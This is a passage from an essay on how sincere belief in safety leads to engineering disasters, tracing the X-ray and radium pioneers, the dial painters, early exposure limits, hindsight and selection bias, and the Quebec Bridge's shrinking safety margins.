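# Sincere belief in safety as a cause of engineering disasters, from the radiation pioneers to AI developers

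## What separates sincere error from ignorance and concealment

Some engineering disasters happen because competent people sincerely believe their work is safe. Such beliefs appear throughout modern technology, from the first X-ray laboratories of 1896 to today's AI companies. Sociologists, psychologists and accident investigators have tried to explain how careful people come to hold them.

Clarence Dally, an early case, was a glassblower who made the bulbs for X-ray tubes in Thomas Edison's New Jersey laboratory. He tested a tube by holding his hand between it and a fluoroscope, a viewing box with a fluorescent screen, and looking at the shadow of his bones. He did this day after day, one of his doctors recalls in the New York World's *Edison Fears Hidden Perils of the X-Rays* (1903). When his left hand became red, swollen and painful, he switched to the right, as the radiology historian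 Adrian Thomas recounts in AuntMinnieEurope's *Was Clarence Dally a radiology martyr or victim?* (2019). He assumed that rest and time away from the tubes would heal him, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Clarence Dally*. He died of cancer in 1904, at 39.

Dally's assumption was a sincere error: a false belief that something is safe, held by people who act on it in good faith.

### Basic vocabulary

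A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, whether or not harm has yet occurred. Dally's tube was a hazard the first day he switched it on, before it had injured his skin.

The safety margin is the distance between the load or condition that engineers expect a system to meet and the one at which it fails. For a structural part, they usually express it as the factor of safety, the load at which the part fails divided by the greatest load they expect it to carry. A cable that breaks at 50 tonnes and never carries more than 10 has a factor of safety of 5. The early X-ray operators had neither of the numbers needed for this calculation. *Hazards of ionising radiation* (Doll, 1995) dates the first measurements of the risk to humans to about half a century after Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895.

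A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, because of luck or one last remaining barrier. Suppose a crane drops its load where a worker was standing a minute earlier. One manager may conclude that the site is safe because nobody was hurt, while another may conclude that the worker escaped only by luck. Most of the trouble depends on which interpretation prevails.

The burden of proof is the rule, stated or tacit, on whether someone must show that work is safe before it continues or that it is dangerous before it stops. When someone must show danger, work continues despite doubts, and the person who is worried has to produce evidence that may not exist until something breaks.

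### Four explanations of a disaster

People usually explain a disaster in one of four ways: nobody could have known about the danger; those involved had evidence of it but sincerely discounted it; they knew the risk and accepted it; or they knew and hid it.

Ignorance is a fair defence of the very first X-ray workers, because their injuries were entirely new, as Thomas points out in AuntMinnieEurope. The defence soon weakens, though, because it depends on exactly what was unknown. For decades nobody knew how much harm a given dose of radiation did, but people learned much sooner that the rays could injure at all. By early 1898, newspapers across the United States had carried stories of X-ray burns.

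Stories of X-ray burns annoyed G. H. Stover, a Denver physician. In February 1898 he gave his local medical society a talk titled *A Protest against the Fear of Dermatitis* (inflammation of the skin). He told his colleagues that a competent operator with proper apparatus ran no danger of burning anyone, and that public fear was hampering surgeons who needed the rays. He had read about a young woman who lost the hair on one side of her head, and had heard that a Denver operator had burned his hands. A colleague in Brooklyn had also told him of six or eight burns from the static machine, the type of generator Stover recommended. He blamed the injuries on the wrong apparatus, too long an exposure, or a tube placed too close, and said the operators in the Brooklyn cases had used the wrong kind of discharge.

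Stover added that he had never known a static machine to cause dermatitis when used "in a rational manner". No number of burns could disprove this claim, because each one could be blamed on irrational use. It must have helped that he was partly right, since long exposure and short distance do make X-ray injuries worse. Yet he often stood with his chest a couple of inches from the tube because he thought that the current mattered most. He had the reports and had thought about them, and his reasons for discounting them were sincere.

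The rival explanation is amoral calculation, in which decision-makers know the risk, weigh it against the gain and go ahead. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this model with the sociologist Diane Vaughan's account of the space shuttle Challenger, lost in 1986. Vaughan argues that the people who approved the launch sincerely believed it was safe. She coined "normalization of deviance" for the process by which people come to accept a departure from what they expected because no disaster has followed. The paper describes amoral calculation as the more comfortable of the two explanations because it blames failures on bad actors. An organization that accepts it can look for villains among its own staff, find none and feel reassured.

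Concealment goes further than amoral calculation because it denies other people the chance to refuse the risk. The motive need not be money. Mihran Kassabian, an American X-ray pioneer who died in 1910, played down his injuries in public for eight years and entered hospital for his first operation under an assumed name. Thomas writes in AuntMinnieEurope that Kassabian did so because he feared the new discipline of radiology would fall into disrepute.

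### Evidence that tells them apart

All four can look alike from the outside, since each can involve a confident public statement followed by an injury. Three kinds of evidence help to separate them, and what to look for differs with each explanation.

| Explanation | Private letters and memos | Own exposure to the hazard | Response to a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody could have known | No mention of the danger | The same as everyone else's | No warning came before the harm |
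| Sincere error | The same confidence as in public | Often full | Reasons why the warning does not apply |
| Amoral calculation | An estimate of the risk beside the cost of avoiding it | Usually small; others bear the risk | A decision to go on, for money or time |
| Concealment | Admissions that contradict public statements | Often precautions for insiders | Steps to keep the warning from spreading |

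Private papers are the best of the three where they survive, because their writers had less reason to pretend. But engineers often voice doubts, so one worried line in a letter does not show that its writer knew a disaster was coming. A lack of incriminating papers is also weak evidence of sincerity, because organizations that are still intact rarely open their files and a fully successful concealment leaves no memo. Some cases that look like sincere error may therefore be concealment.

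Self-exposure is harder to fake. Stover estimated that he had stood with his chest almost against the tube about thirty times, for fifteen minutes at a time, while others watched his heart beat, a total of seven and a half hours. He said he mentioned this simply to show that he believed what he was saying. It does show that, but it was very poor evidence about whether the rays were dangerous. He was speaking little more than two years after Röntgen's discovery, and the New York World reported Dally's surgeon as describing five years of treatment before the cancer in the left hand forced an amputation. Stover's good health in 1898 could have meant that the rays were perfectly safe or that an injury had not yet had time to appear.

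The test cannot show that an assurance was sincere when the person who gave it was not the person in the beam. In *Dangers Incurred by the X-Ray Operator*, Eller (1920) describes buying an X-ray machine for his dental practice and asking about protection. He was repeatedly told that he needed no lead screen beyond the lead glass around the tube, and he assumed that the men who made and sold the machine ought to know. About a year later, a rash broke out on the fingers of his right hand. Eller's belief was plainly sincere, but it remains unclear whether the sellers' was, since they risked nothing by being wrong.

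Even people who fully expose themselves to a hazard do not always think it is safe. *In the Name of Science*, a study of the early X-ray investigators, quotes a 1926 newspaper report on Frederick Baetjer of Johns Hopkins University, who had lost eight fingers and an eye and had just had his seventy-second operation. He planned to go on working. Baetjer can hardly have been mistaken about the hazard. He had accepted it for himself, which is different from accepting it on behalf of a patient or a passenger. Self-exposure therefore shows that a person is sincere about something, but it gives very little indication of whether their judgement is good.

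How people respond to a warning is often the best sign of whether they were ignorant of a danger or discounted evidence of it, but judging their response requires accurate dates. Edison told the New York World in 1903 that he had stopped his X-ray experiments two years earlier, after one of his eyes went out of focus, and that he had cautioned Dally at the time. In the same article, Dally's surgeon said Dally had first come to him nearly seven years before, which would be late 1896. If both men were right, X-ray work in the laboratory continued for more than four years after one of its own staff was visibly injured. Smithsonian magazine puts Dally's first lesions in 1900, which would shorten the delay to about a year. The earlier date looks better supported, since Thomas also describes almost six years of pain by 1902.

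Many cases are mixed. Thomas cites an old distinction between victims, who do not know what is happening to them, and martyrs, who do, and concludes that Dally was both, because Dally carried on after becoming aware of the danger. Kassabian exposed himself to radiation and concealed the result. In a large organization, an engineer may believe a design is safe while a manager has chosen not to ask and a salesman has seen a complaint and filed it. Barkett and colleagues argue that organizations drift towards failure without negligence or malice, yet they also write that Boeing's engineers knew the risks of the 737 MAX, the airliner that crashed twice in 2018 and 2019. Asking who believed what, and when, is usually more useful than picking one label for the whole affair.

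### Hindsight bias

Anyone who reads about a disaster already knows how it ended, and this distorts how they read it. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) defines the term as people's tendency, after learning of an event, to think it was easier to predict than it really was.

The classic measurement is in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff. He gave students in Israel a description, about 150 words long, of an obscure historical event or a clinical case, with four possible outcomes. One group read only the description. Four other groups also read a final sentence that reported an outcome as true, a different one for each group, so three of the four received a false report. Everyone then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the description.

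One passage described the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. English-speaking students who weren't told the outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Being told that the Gurkhas had won raised the average estimate for a Gurkha victory from 21.3% to 38.4%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across six versions of the experiment. In all 24, people who were told that an outcome had happened rated it more probable than people who weren't told, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

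The students also rated the relevance of each sentence in the description on a seven-point scale. One sentence said that the British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Hebrew-speaking students who were given no outcome rated it 4.28, while those who believed the British had won rated it 5.78 and those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. After an accident, a warning memo can likewise stand out from the other memos of the same month because readers know what followed.

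Trying to ignore the outcome hardly helped. When Fischhoff asked a second set of students to answer as if they did not know it, the average shift was still 9.2 points. He asked a third set to guess how students who had not heard the outcome had answered, which is close to what a historian or a board of inquiry has to do, and the shift was 8.7 points. In a related study, he and a colleague had people predict the results of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, and later asked them to recall their predictions. For events they believed had happened, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. This is a reason to trust a letter written before an accident over a recollection given after it, including Edison's recollection that he had cautioned Dally.

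The size of the effect in this particular experiment is in some doubt. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the experiment. A 2021 study of 890 people found a clear effect of 0.60 standard deviations. *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study* (Seda et al., 2025) found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and only a small effect, 0.12, after pooling all comparisons. The atlas also lists a failed replication from 2024, but its summary is worded so much like that of the Brazilian study that the two may well report the same data.

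*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a retrospective on the 1975 paper, reports hindsight bias in a wide variety of experimental and real-world settings. In one of the most relevant experiments, on legal blame, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995, *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*) asked some participants whether a city should take a precaution against flooding, and others, told that a flood had happened, whether the city had been negligent not to take it. According to Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023), 24% of the first group called for the precaution, and 56.9% of the second said the city should have taken it.

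Roese and Vohs consider it proper to apply what an accident teaches to present and future decisions, but a mistake to use it to judge the competence of people who did not yet know it. The law of many countries makes the same distinction and lets courts judge a defendant only on what he or she could reasonably have known at the time. The rule is difficult to follow, since warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, according to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research*. It might help more to have them reconstruct the earlier point of view, which for a disaster means asking what else the engineer was dealing with that week, how many similar warnings had not been followed by an accident, and what it would have taken to act on every one of them.

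### Selection

The other trap is that the cases we know about are a biased sample. Confident projects that end well seldom get an inquiry, so their files stay closed and the warnings they ignored are forgotten. *Early X-ray workers*, a study of the risk that the pioneers ran, counts 412 recorded victims. That count alone cannot show how dangerous the work was, because that also requires the number of people who did it and came to no harm.

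Studying only disasters can make confidence look like a cause when it is not. In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 projects have confident teams, 100 have teams with doubts, and 1% of each group ends in disaster. An investigator who studies only the ten disasters will find confident teams behind nine of them, although confidence made no difference to the risk.

Barkett and colleagues chose their historical cases because the records were good, and they say that such cases establish how the dynamics operate, not how often they end in failure. They also concede that the full evidence exists only after the failure has happened. A well-documented disaster can therefore show, step by step, how a sincere belief led to harm. To learn how much such beliefs raise the risk, researchers also need to study recorded near misses and projects that had similar warnings but ended well, and to run experiments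 in which they control who receives the reassuring news.

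## X-rays and radium, 1895 to 1941

Röntgen's first paper on X-rays appeared on 28 December 1895, and reports of injury followed within about three months. In March 1896 John Daniel, a physicist at Vanderbilt University, persuaded the dean of its medical school to have his skull X-rayed as an experiment. Three weeks later the dean's hair fell out. *Who was William Rollins and what can we learn?* (White, 2005) says the people who recorded this treated it as a joke. *Discovery of Harmful Effects* reports that Edison described eye injuries that March too, and that by June experimenters were being warned not to get too close to the tubes.

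Pusey (1900), in *Roentgen-rays in the treatment of skin diseases*, found X-ray injuries as astonishing as the rays themselves, because what seemed to be a form of light, and caused no pain, could kill tissue. He knew of no earlier clinical experience that would have let anyone foresee the severe cases.

Operators put their hands in the beam to check the strength of the rays. The gas pressure inside an early tube drifted, and the rays' penetrating power, or "hardness", drifted with it. Doctors used the same hand test as Dally before they brought in a patient, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Moments in radiology history*. Showmen also put their hands in the beam. William Paley, a New York electrician, ran an X-ray exhibition in the summer and autumn of 1896 and held up the objects himself. The Phonoscope's *Human Tissues Injured by Constant Contact* reported that his fingernails and skin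 came off.

Late that year Elihu Thomson, an American engineer and inventor, tested the danger by holding a finger of his left hand in the beam for half an hour a day over several days. (White says it was the index finger; Lambert, in *Radiation*, says the little finger.) The finger turned red, swelled and hurt, and a weeping blister formed. Thomson warned others against overexposure, "or there may be cause for regret when too late". By 30 November the New York Press had covered the story in *Danger Lies in the X Rays*.

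### Electricity, ozone and sensitive skin

Thomson had shown that an X-ray tube could injure people, but not which of its effects caused the injuries. The tube ran on many thousands of volts, so charge gathered on the glass and the air around it smelled of ozone. White reports that in 1896 the inventor Nikola Tesla blamed the burns on ozone or nitrous acid. Tesla took the injuries seriously enough to look for rules that would prevent them, but he also wrote that no experimenter need be deterred from using the rays freely, and that it was entirely wrong to publish remarks that might impede progress.

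By 1898 most specialists blamed electricity for the burns. Doctors had treated patients with electric currents for decades and knew that a strong discharge could burn skin, whereas nobody could see or feel an X-ray. Lambert writes that people assumed that an agent they could not sense could do no harm.

People who accepted the electrical theory placed an earthed sheet of aluminium between the tube and the patient as a safeguard. Charles Leonard, who took X-rays at the University of Pennsylvania's hospital, thought that it gave absolute protection. Most X-rays pass easily through thin aluminium, yet the leading American textbook still recommended the sheet in 1903. It may have seemed to work, since aluminium absorbs some of the softest rays, which the skin would otherwise absorb.

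Thomson never accepted the electrical theory, and in 1898 he published further evidence against it. Leonard replied that researchers must first eliminate every other cause that experience had shown could produce similar burns. This was reasonable advice for a laboratory, but in a clinic it put the burden of proof on anyone who thought the rays dangerous, and patients and operators continued to absorb them during the dispute. Commercial interest may also have influenced the argument. The induction coil Thomson had developed to drive X-ray tubes competed with a static machine developed by G. A. Frei, who had announced in December 1896 that X-rays were harmless when a static machine produced them.

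One experiment with bacteria seemed to show that electricity from the tube, rather than X-rays, caused the harm. The experimenters exposed one culture to X-rays and another to the charge around the tube's negative end, and covered only the X-ray culture with grounded aluminium, to keep stray charge off it. The uncovered bacteria died. In 1900 Robert Kienböck, a radiologist in Vienna, pointed out that the aluminium had also kept out sunlight, which had presumably killed the uncovered culture. His own experiments pointed to the X-rays as the cause, and a German dermatologist had confirmed his results by June 1901.

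Some physicians blamed the injured. Stover, the Denver physician who protested against the fear of burns, blamed poor technique, and some of his colleagues suspected unusually sensitive skin. An operator whose hands still looked healthy could easily conclude that his own skin was not sensitive. White notes that C. Edmund Kells, a New Orleans dentist, believed he was immune. Surgeons later removed three of his fingers, then the hand, then the arm, and he took his own life in 1928.

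A few people denied the injuries altogether. In 1897 the editor of the American X-Ray Journal wrote that he could find no rational ground for believing that X-rays had ever injured human tissue. Heber Robarts had founded the journal that year and was its first editor. According to *Radiation Evangelists* (2020), a history of early radiation therapy, he developed cancer from his X-ray work, took up radium partly in the hope of curing it, and died from his radiation exposure.

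### Rollins's guinea pigs and Codman's survey

William Rollins, a Boston dentist with a medical degree, tested the effect of X-rays separately from that of electricity. He placed two guinea pigs in grounded metal chambers, which kept out electric charge but let in the X-rays, and exposed them for two hours. They died after 8 and 11 days. He published the result in February 1901 and recommended three precautions: ray-blocking glasses for anyone using a fluoroscope, a box around the tube that lets out only the smallest useful beam, and a cover over every part of the patient not being examined.

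Rollins also proposed testing the box by leaving a photographic plate outside it. If the plate did not fog within seven minutes, he considered the shielding good enough. Lambert calls this the first "tolerance" dose for X-rays. It was based on the sensitivity of photographic plates, since nobody knew how much radiation a person could stand, but it gave operators something to measure.

Two weeks after the guinea-pig paper, Ernest Codman replied in the same Boston journal with *No Practical Danger from the X-ray*. Codman was a surgeon who took X-rays at the city's children's hospital. He complained that a headline such as "X-Light Kills" gave the wrong impression, and said the daily use of X-rays in large hospitals without harm deserved bolder type than the deaths of two guinea pigs.

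Codman's objection to the guinea pig experiment was reasonable, because two animals without controls are weak evidence. Rollins seems to have recognized this, because in January 1902 he published a repeat that added two control animals, kept in the same chambers without X-rays. The exposed animals died and the controls lived. Codman's own evidence was weaker than it looked, because hospitals had used X-rays for barely five years and he counted only the harm that had already appeared.

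Lindell (2019), in *Pandora's Box*, recalls asking the driver of an old Swiss mountain railway in 1951 whether he ever feared that the car would topple. The driver replied that it had run every day since 1883, so it was obviously safe. His reasoning ignores wear, but people would notice a toppling car immediately, whereas an operator who received a dangerous dose of X-rays in 1901 went home feeling well.

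Codman's *A study of the cases of accidental X-ray burns hitherto recorded* (1902) systematically reviewed the published cases in about thirty pages. British and German societies had both sent out inquiries in 1898 without a clear result, and the organizer of an American survey had left the cause to "the electricians". But Codman's study could not include burns that nobody had reported or illnesses that were still developing. In October 1902, seven months after it came out, a physician in Hamburg showed his colleagues a skin cancer that had grown from an X-ray ulcer.

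Rollins kept writing. White counts at least 183 articles by February 1904, and says that the profession paid little attention until radiation workers began to die. One neglected warning was against X-raying pregnant women, because Rollins had found in animals that X-rays could damage a foetus. In 1958 the British epidemiologist Alice Stewart linked such X-rays to childhood leukaemia. Lambert writes that doctors at first disbelieved her too, although other researchers later confirmed her finding.

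### Why the delay misled

Radiation does most of its damage to a cell's genetic material, and a damaged cell often functions normally until it tries to divide. Skin therefore looks healthy until the layer that renews it fails. The main reddening comes about ten days after a single large dose, and hair falls out after about three weeks, as the dean's did. Cancer starts from a cell that survives with altered genes, and usually takes years to become visible.

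An invented case shows how this affects an operator's judgement. The operator checks his tube with his left hand on 250 days a year, and each check gives the hand one-fiftieth of an erythema dose, the amount of X-rays that reddens the skin when received all at once. The symptoms in the table are typical of the early X-ray workers, though the timing of symptoms varied greatly.

| Time since he began | Total dose to the hand, in erythema doses | What he might notice |
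|---|---|---|
| First day | 0.02 | Nothing |
| 10 weeks | 1 | Nothing, or slight dryness |
| 1 year | 5 | Dry skin and brittle nails |
| 5 years | 25 | Cracks and sores that hardly heal |
| 7 years or more | 35 or more | In some operators, cancer |

The skin repairs much of the damage by the next morning, so a total dose that would have burned him in a single sitting leaves almost no mark. Throughout the first ten weeks, he has good reason to think the check is harmless. If he stops at the first sore that will not heal, he will already have absorbed 25 erythema doses, and any cancer they have started will continue to grow.

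Delay is even more misleading when the number of users is growing. Suppose the number doubles every year and serious harm takes five years to appear. Only 1 in 32 of today's users began five years ago or earlier. Even if the work eventually injures every user, about 97% can still truthfully say they have never been hurt.

Dally's illness developed faster because he preferred the most powerful tubes he could find. His hair fell out, his face wrinkled and a sore opened on his left hand, yet he felt only soreness and numbness. By August 1903 he had lost his left arm and four fingers of his right hand. His surgeon told the New York World that he saw no further danger unless Dally went back to his experiments. Dally died fourteen months later, and the Schenectady Union ran the headline *Martyr to Science* (1904).

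Edison warned about excessive exposure in 1896 but continued his own experiments until about 1901. He seems to have thought that only excessive exposure was dangerous and that his own tube was too weak to cause it. When he stopped, he also abandoned a fluorescent X-ray lamp he had been developing, because he concluded that it would kill anyone who used it continuously. It is less clear how far he had changed his mind about X-rays in general. He told the New York World that he was afraid of them, but the Daily Mail quoted him that summer as saying that a quarter of an inch of lead gave ample protection and that he would carry on if his wife let him.

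Kassabian, who hid his injuries to protect radiology's reputation, wrote a textbook on X-rays. He also kept notes and photographs of his hands as they deteriorated, hoping other doctors could use them after his death. He plainly understood what was happening to him, at least towards the end. Sister Blandina, a nun who became a radiographer in Cologne in 1898, tested tubes with her hand and steadied frightened children in the beam. White records strong redness and swelling after six months, then cancer and several amputations. She died in 1916.

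By 1911 doctors had reported more than fifty X-ray cancers. Writers of the time described the dead as martyrs, and *In the Name of Science* argues that their suffering helped give the new profession its identity and authority. That must have made it harder to see an amputation as evidence that something was wrong with ordinary practice.

Therapists had better grounds for their faith, because they could see tumours shrink. *Radiation Evangelists* attributes much of the harm to the treatment visibly working long before anyone understood how. Some therapists who worried about unknown risks exposed themselves along with their patients, as if sharing the risk justified it. In 1900 a president of the Röntgen Society in London observed that doctors also knew most drugs only by their results. He was right, but doctors could usually see a drug's effects within days, while radiation damage could take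 much longer to appear.

### Pierre and Marie Curie

The Curies announced the discovery of radium in 1898, and by the end of 1900 two German researchers had reported that it burned the skin. Pierre Curie repeated the observation on himself by fixing a fairly weak radium salt to his arm for ten hours. The skin turned red but did not hurt. The redness deepened over the following days, and around the twentieth day scabs formed, followed by an open sore. After 52 days about a square centimetre had still not healed. He published the result in 1901 with the physicist Henri Becquerel, who had burned himself by carrying a tube of radium in his waistcoat pocket.

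Pierre Curie understood the delay between exposure and injury better than most radiologists. In his Nobel lecture of 1905 he said that a person could carry a small tube of radium in a pocket for a few hours and feel nothing. Two weeks later the skin would redden, then break down into a sore that was hard to heal. Longer exposure could lead to paralysis and death. The year before, he and two colleagues had reported that radium emanation, the gas now called radon, killed animals that breathed it. He also saw that a substance able to destroy skin might destroy tumours, and he went on handling radium almost every day. He died in 1906 when a wagon ran him over, so nobody learned how his exposure would have affected him in the long term.

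In 1920, Marie Curie's sight was failing and she had a constant humming in her ears. She wrote to her sister that radium might have something to do with it, but that nobody could say so for certain. She had cataract operations under an assumed name. She did not deny the hazard, and introduced lead screens and regular blood tests at her institute, but she was reluctant to blame radium for particular illnesses, including her own, and tended to recommend fresh air. She was right that a single case of cataract or anaemia seldom proves its cause, but anyone who waits for proof in each case may never act on a pattern across many cases.

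Marie Curie died in July 1934, probably of aplastic anaemia, a failure of the bone marrow to make blood cells. Her doctors blamed her long exposure to radiation, which most people took to mean radium. In 1995, when France moved her remains to the Panthéon in Paris, the national radiation protection office measured the radioactivity in her coffin and found that it was low. Radium takes about 1,600 years to lose half its activity, so a large amount in her bones would still have been there. The office suggested that a likelier cause was her X-ray work in the First World War, when she equipped and ran mobile X-ray units for the French army, often with little shielding.

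The measurement is good evidence that she had not swallowed or inhaled much radium. It is little help in estimating her exposure to radium outside her body, because gamma rays from a dish on the bench pass through a person and leave nothing behind to measure. She spent decades near such sources. X-rays and radium may both have contributed, and we cannot determine the proportion from the coffin.

### The dial painters

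From 1917, young women in New Jersey, and later elsewhere, painted watch and instrument dials with a luminous paint of radium and zinc sulphide. They shaped their brushes to a fine point with their lips, which let them work faster and earn more, and they swallowed a little paint each time.

Many doctors thought that a little radium was good for people. Large doses shrank tumours, and physicists had found radon in the waters of famous spas, which seemed to explain cures credited to those spas for centuries. Doctors reasoned that if a large dose destroyed tissue, a small one might stimulate it. Lambert reports sales of 400,000 bottles of one radium drink, Radithor, between 1925 and 1930. Eben Byers, an American industrialist and golfer, died after drinking about a thousand bottles.

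The amount of radium in a dial painter's body was tiny compared with what a hospital kept in sealed tubes, which helped make it seem safe. Most of radium's energy comes off as alpha particles, which cannot pass through the wall of a tube or the dead outer layer of the skin. But when a person swallows radium, the body builds some of it into bone, as it does with calcium, and the alpha particles strike nearby living cells for decades. Years of experience with sealed radium outside the body were therefore almost no guide to the danger of a few millionths of a gram inside it.

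Dentists noticed the damage first. Theodore Blum of New York described a former dial painter's decaying jaw in 1924 and called the condition "radium jaw". Others had suspected phosphorus, a known cause of jaw disease in match workers. In 1925 Harrison Martland, a pathologist in Newark, New Jersey, found radium in the bones and organs of workers who had died. He also measured radon in the breath of living painters, which showed that they had radium in their bodies. Before this test, doctors had no way to detect the cause in a living patient.

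Sabin von Sochocky, who invented the paint and helped found the company that made it, assisted Martland with the tests, which showed that von Sochocky's own breath was heavily radioactive. He died of aplastic anaemia in 1928. He knew that radium could burn, since he had cut off the tip of one finger after some lodged in it. One former painter testified that he had once told her not to put the brush in her mouth because it would make her ill. Yet he handled radium carelessly for years and predicted that people would one day light their rooms with it. His own exposure suggests that he badly underestimated the hazard. If the painter remembered correctly, he still knew enough to have stopped the practice throughout the factory.

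His former company behaved differently after 1924. Its president, Arthur Roeder, had asked Cecil Drinker, a Harvard physiologist, to inspect the factory. Drinker, his wife Katherine and their colleague William Castle found luminous dust on the workers' skin, hair and clothes, and abnormal blood in almost everyone they tested. In June 1924 they reported that radium was the probable cause of the illness and recommended precautions. Roeder disputed the findings and opposed publication. The version that reached New Jersey's labour department described the women as in perfect condition. When the Drinkers learned of this in 1925, they published the full report despite the threat of a lawsuit.

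Roeder may have convinced himself that the Drinkers were wrong, but that hardly excuses altering their conclusions. Sincere doubt would have been a reason to commission another study. The change denied state officials the chance to judge the evidence and the painters the chance to refuse the risk. According to Lambert, researchers later found 55 bone cancers in a group of nearly 3,000 dial painters.

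### The first exposure limits

Rules for protection existed long before limits on dose. A Hamburg radiologist published precautions in 1903 and called the hand test dangerous. The German Radiological Society issued its own rules in 1913. These rules covered how operators should shield themselves but set no maximum dose.

In 1925 Arthur Mutscheller, a German-born physicist in New York, proposed that an operator should receive no more than one-hundredth of an erythema dose in a month. Lambert puts this very roughly at 700 millisieverts a year, 35 times today's limit of 20 for workers. At Mutscheller's limit, an operator would take a little over eight years to accumulate an erythema dose, whereas the hypothetical operator in the table took ten weeks.

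Mutscheller had estimated the doses that staff received at several well-shielded X-ray installations and found no sign of injury among them. This was an advance, because an engineer could now calculate how thick a lead screen had to be. But he based his limit on the same kind of evidence Codman had used in 1901, the absence of visible harm in people at work. The limit guarded against burns, and Lambert finds no sign that those who set such limits allowed for cancers that might appear decades later.

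Publicity helped unite the profession. When the British radiologist William Ironside Bruce died in 1921, newspapers questioned the shielding of X-ray tubes, and the Roentgen Society responded by mocking the scientific competence of the press. In 1928 an international congress in Stockholm adopted the roentgen as a common unit of exposure and set up a committee on protection, which later became the International Commission on Radiological Protection. The committee's first recommendations covered lead thickness, working hours and holidays, and were based on expert agreement. In 1934 the committee adopted a limit of 0.2 roentgens a day, which was close to Mutscheller's figure and had no better evidence behind it.

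The radium limit of 1941 was based on doses that researchers had measured in people. The United States was about to need many luminous dials for its ships and aircraft, and a committee under the National Bureau of Standards had to decide how much radium a worker could safely carry in the body. Robley Evans, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had data on 27 people with radium in their bodies. All 20 who carried 1.2 micrograms or more had some injury, while the other seven, who carried less than 0.5 micrograms, had none.

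Many of these exposures had happened fifteen or twenty years earlier, so slow injuries had had time to appear. But seven people is still a very small sample. If the true risk of injury at their level had been as high as 35%, all seven would still have had about a 1 in 20 chance of being unharmed. The committee allowed for this with a safety margin. Evans later recalled asking the members what level they would be comfortable with if the worker were their own wife or daughter. They agreed on 0.1 micrograms, a fifth of the level below which nobody had shown injury and a twelfth of the smallest amount known to have caused any.

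The radium limit, like the 1925 figure, assumed that a low enough dose did no harm. Radiation experts who met in Canada in 1949 dropped that assumption and concluded that any exposure might carry some risk and that doses should be as low as practicable.

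## Bridges whose margins were cut after earlier successes, 1900 to 1940

Bridge engineers in 1900 could calculate the load on a steel part and compare it with the load that would break it, while the early X-ray operators had no equivalent check. But the engineers' rules came from existing bridges, so anyone who built a much longer or lighter one had to assume that the rules still held.

Enlarging a structure can use up its safety margin even if its proportions stay the same. The American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC 2006) recounts Galileo's stories of large ships and obelisks that broke up spontaneously, although their builders had carefully copied the proportions of smaller ones that worked. If engineers enlarge every dimension of a bridge by an eighth, lengthening a span from 1,600 feet to 1,800, the weight grows by 42% but the cross-section of each part grows by only 27%. The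 stress on the steel from the bridge's own weight therefore rises by an eighth.

### The Quebec Bridge

In 1899 Theodore Cooper, a New York consulting engineer, chose the Phoenix Bridge Company's design for a railway bridge over the St Lawrence near Quebec. The Pennsylvania company had offered the lowest price. Its design was for a cantilever bridge, in which two arms reach out from piers and hold up a shorter span between them, with a main span of 1,600 feet. The next year Cooper recommended lengthening the main span to 1,800 feet. According to ENR, a construction magazine, he said that piers closer to shore would be safer from ice and quicker to build. Griggs (2021) points out in *Quebec Bridge, The First Failure, 1907* that the longer span would also beat the world record for a cantilever, the 1,710 feet of Scotland's Forth Bridge.

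Few engineers in North America had Cooper's reputation. The Royal Commission's *Quebec Bridge Inquiry Report* (1908) concluded that his presence gave nearly everyone "a false feeling of security".

Cooper had recommended the longer span on condition that he could allow higher stresses in the steel. In 1903 the Canadian government's bridge engineer, R. C. Douglas, objected to those stresses. His superior, Collingwood Schreiber, sided with Cooper, and Douglas lost all authority over the bridge. Schreiber then proposed hiring another engineer to check the drawings. Cooper protested that this would make him a subordinate, and Phoenix's chief engineer, John Deans, lobbied against it because of the delay it would cause. Within weeks the government dropped the idea. Schreiber still had to approve the plans, but his department treated Cooper's signature as final.

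The Royal Commission on the Quebec Bridge found that the bridge's stresses were higher than any established by past practice. It also reported that New York City had already adopted stresses as high for its own large bridges. Both statements can be true if the New York bridges were too new to count as past practice.

The designers also underestimated the bridge's weight. Designers have to estimate this weight before they can size the parts, then calculate it from the drawings and revise the estimate until the two figures agree. In April 1904 P. L. Szlapka, Phoenix's designing engineer, put the weight at no more than about 62.7 million pounds. The weight calculated from the finished drawings was 73.3 million, about 17% more. ENR and *Collapse of the Quebec Bridge, 1907*, a journal paper, trace the error to the lengthening of the span, after which nobody recalculated the weight. The commissioners,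 however, thought a poor first estimate was more or less unavoidable on such a bridge, and that the mistake was failing to correct it as the drawings progressed.

Production pressure contributed to this. The designers did little between 1900 and 1903 because the bridge company had no money. Then the government backed the company's bonds and asked for the bridge by 1908, in time for Quebec's tercentenary. In the rush, nobody revised the weights. Cooper learned of the error from a report dated 1 February 1906, when six panels were already standing. He estimated that it raised the stresses by 7 to 10%, thought this was still safe, and let the work continue.

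Several decisions can each use up part of the same safety margin. Suppose designers calculate that a hypothetical part will fail at a load of 100 and expect it to carry 50, which gives a factor of safety of 2. If they allow a fifth more stress, the part carries 60 and the factor falls to 1.67. If the structure then turns out a tenth heavier, the load rises to 66 and the factor falls to about 1.5, which still seems adequate. But if nobody has tested a part of that size and it actually fails at 65, it will break under the load of 66.

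The untested parts of the Quebec Bridge were the lower chords, the long members that carried compression along the bottom of the arms. Each had four deep, thin steel ribs, joined by a lattice of light bars to make them act as one. Inspectors noticed wavy ribs in 1905, before the chords carried any load. Norman McLure, who inspected the site for Cooper, reported more of them in 1906 and calculated that they could do no harm as long as the lattice held, and by 1907 people on the project were used to seeing slightly bent ribs.

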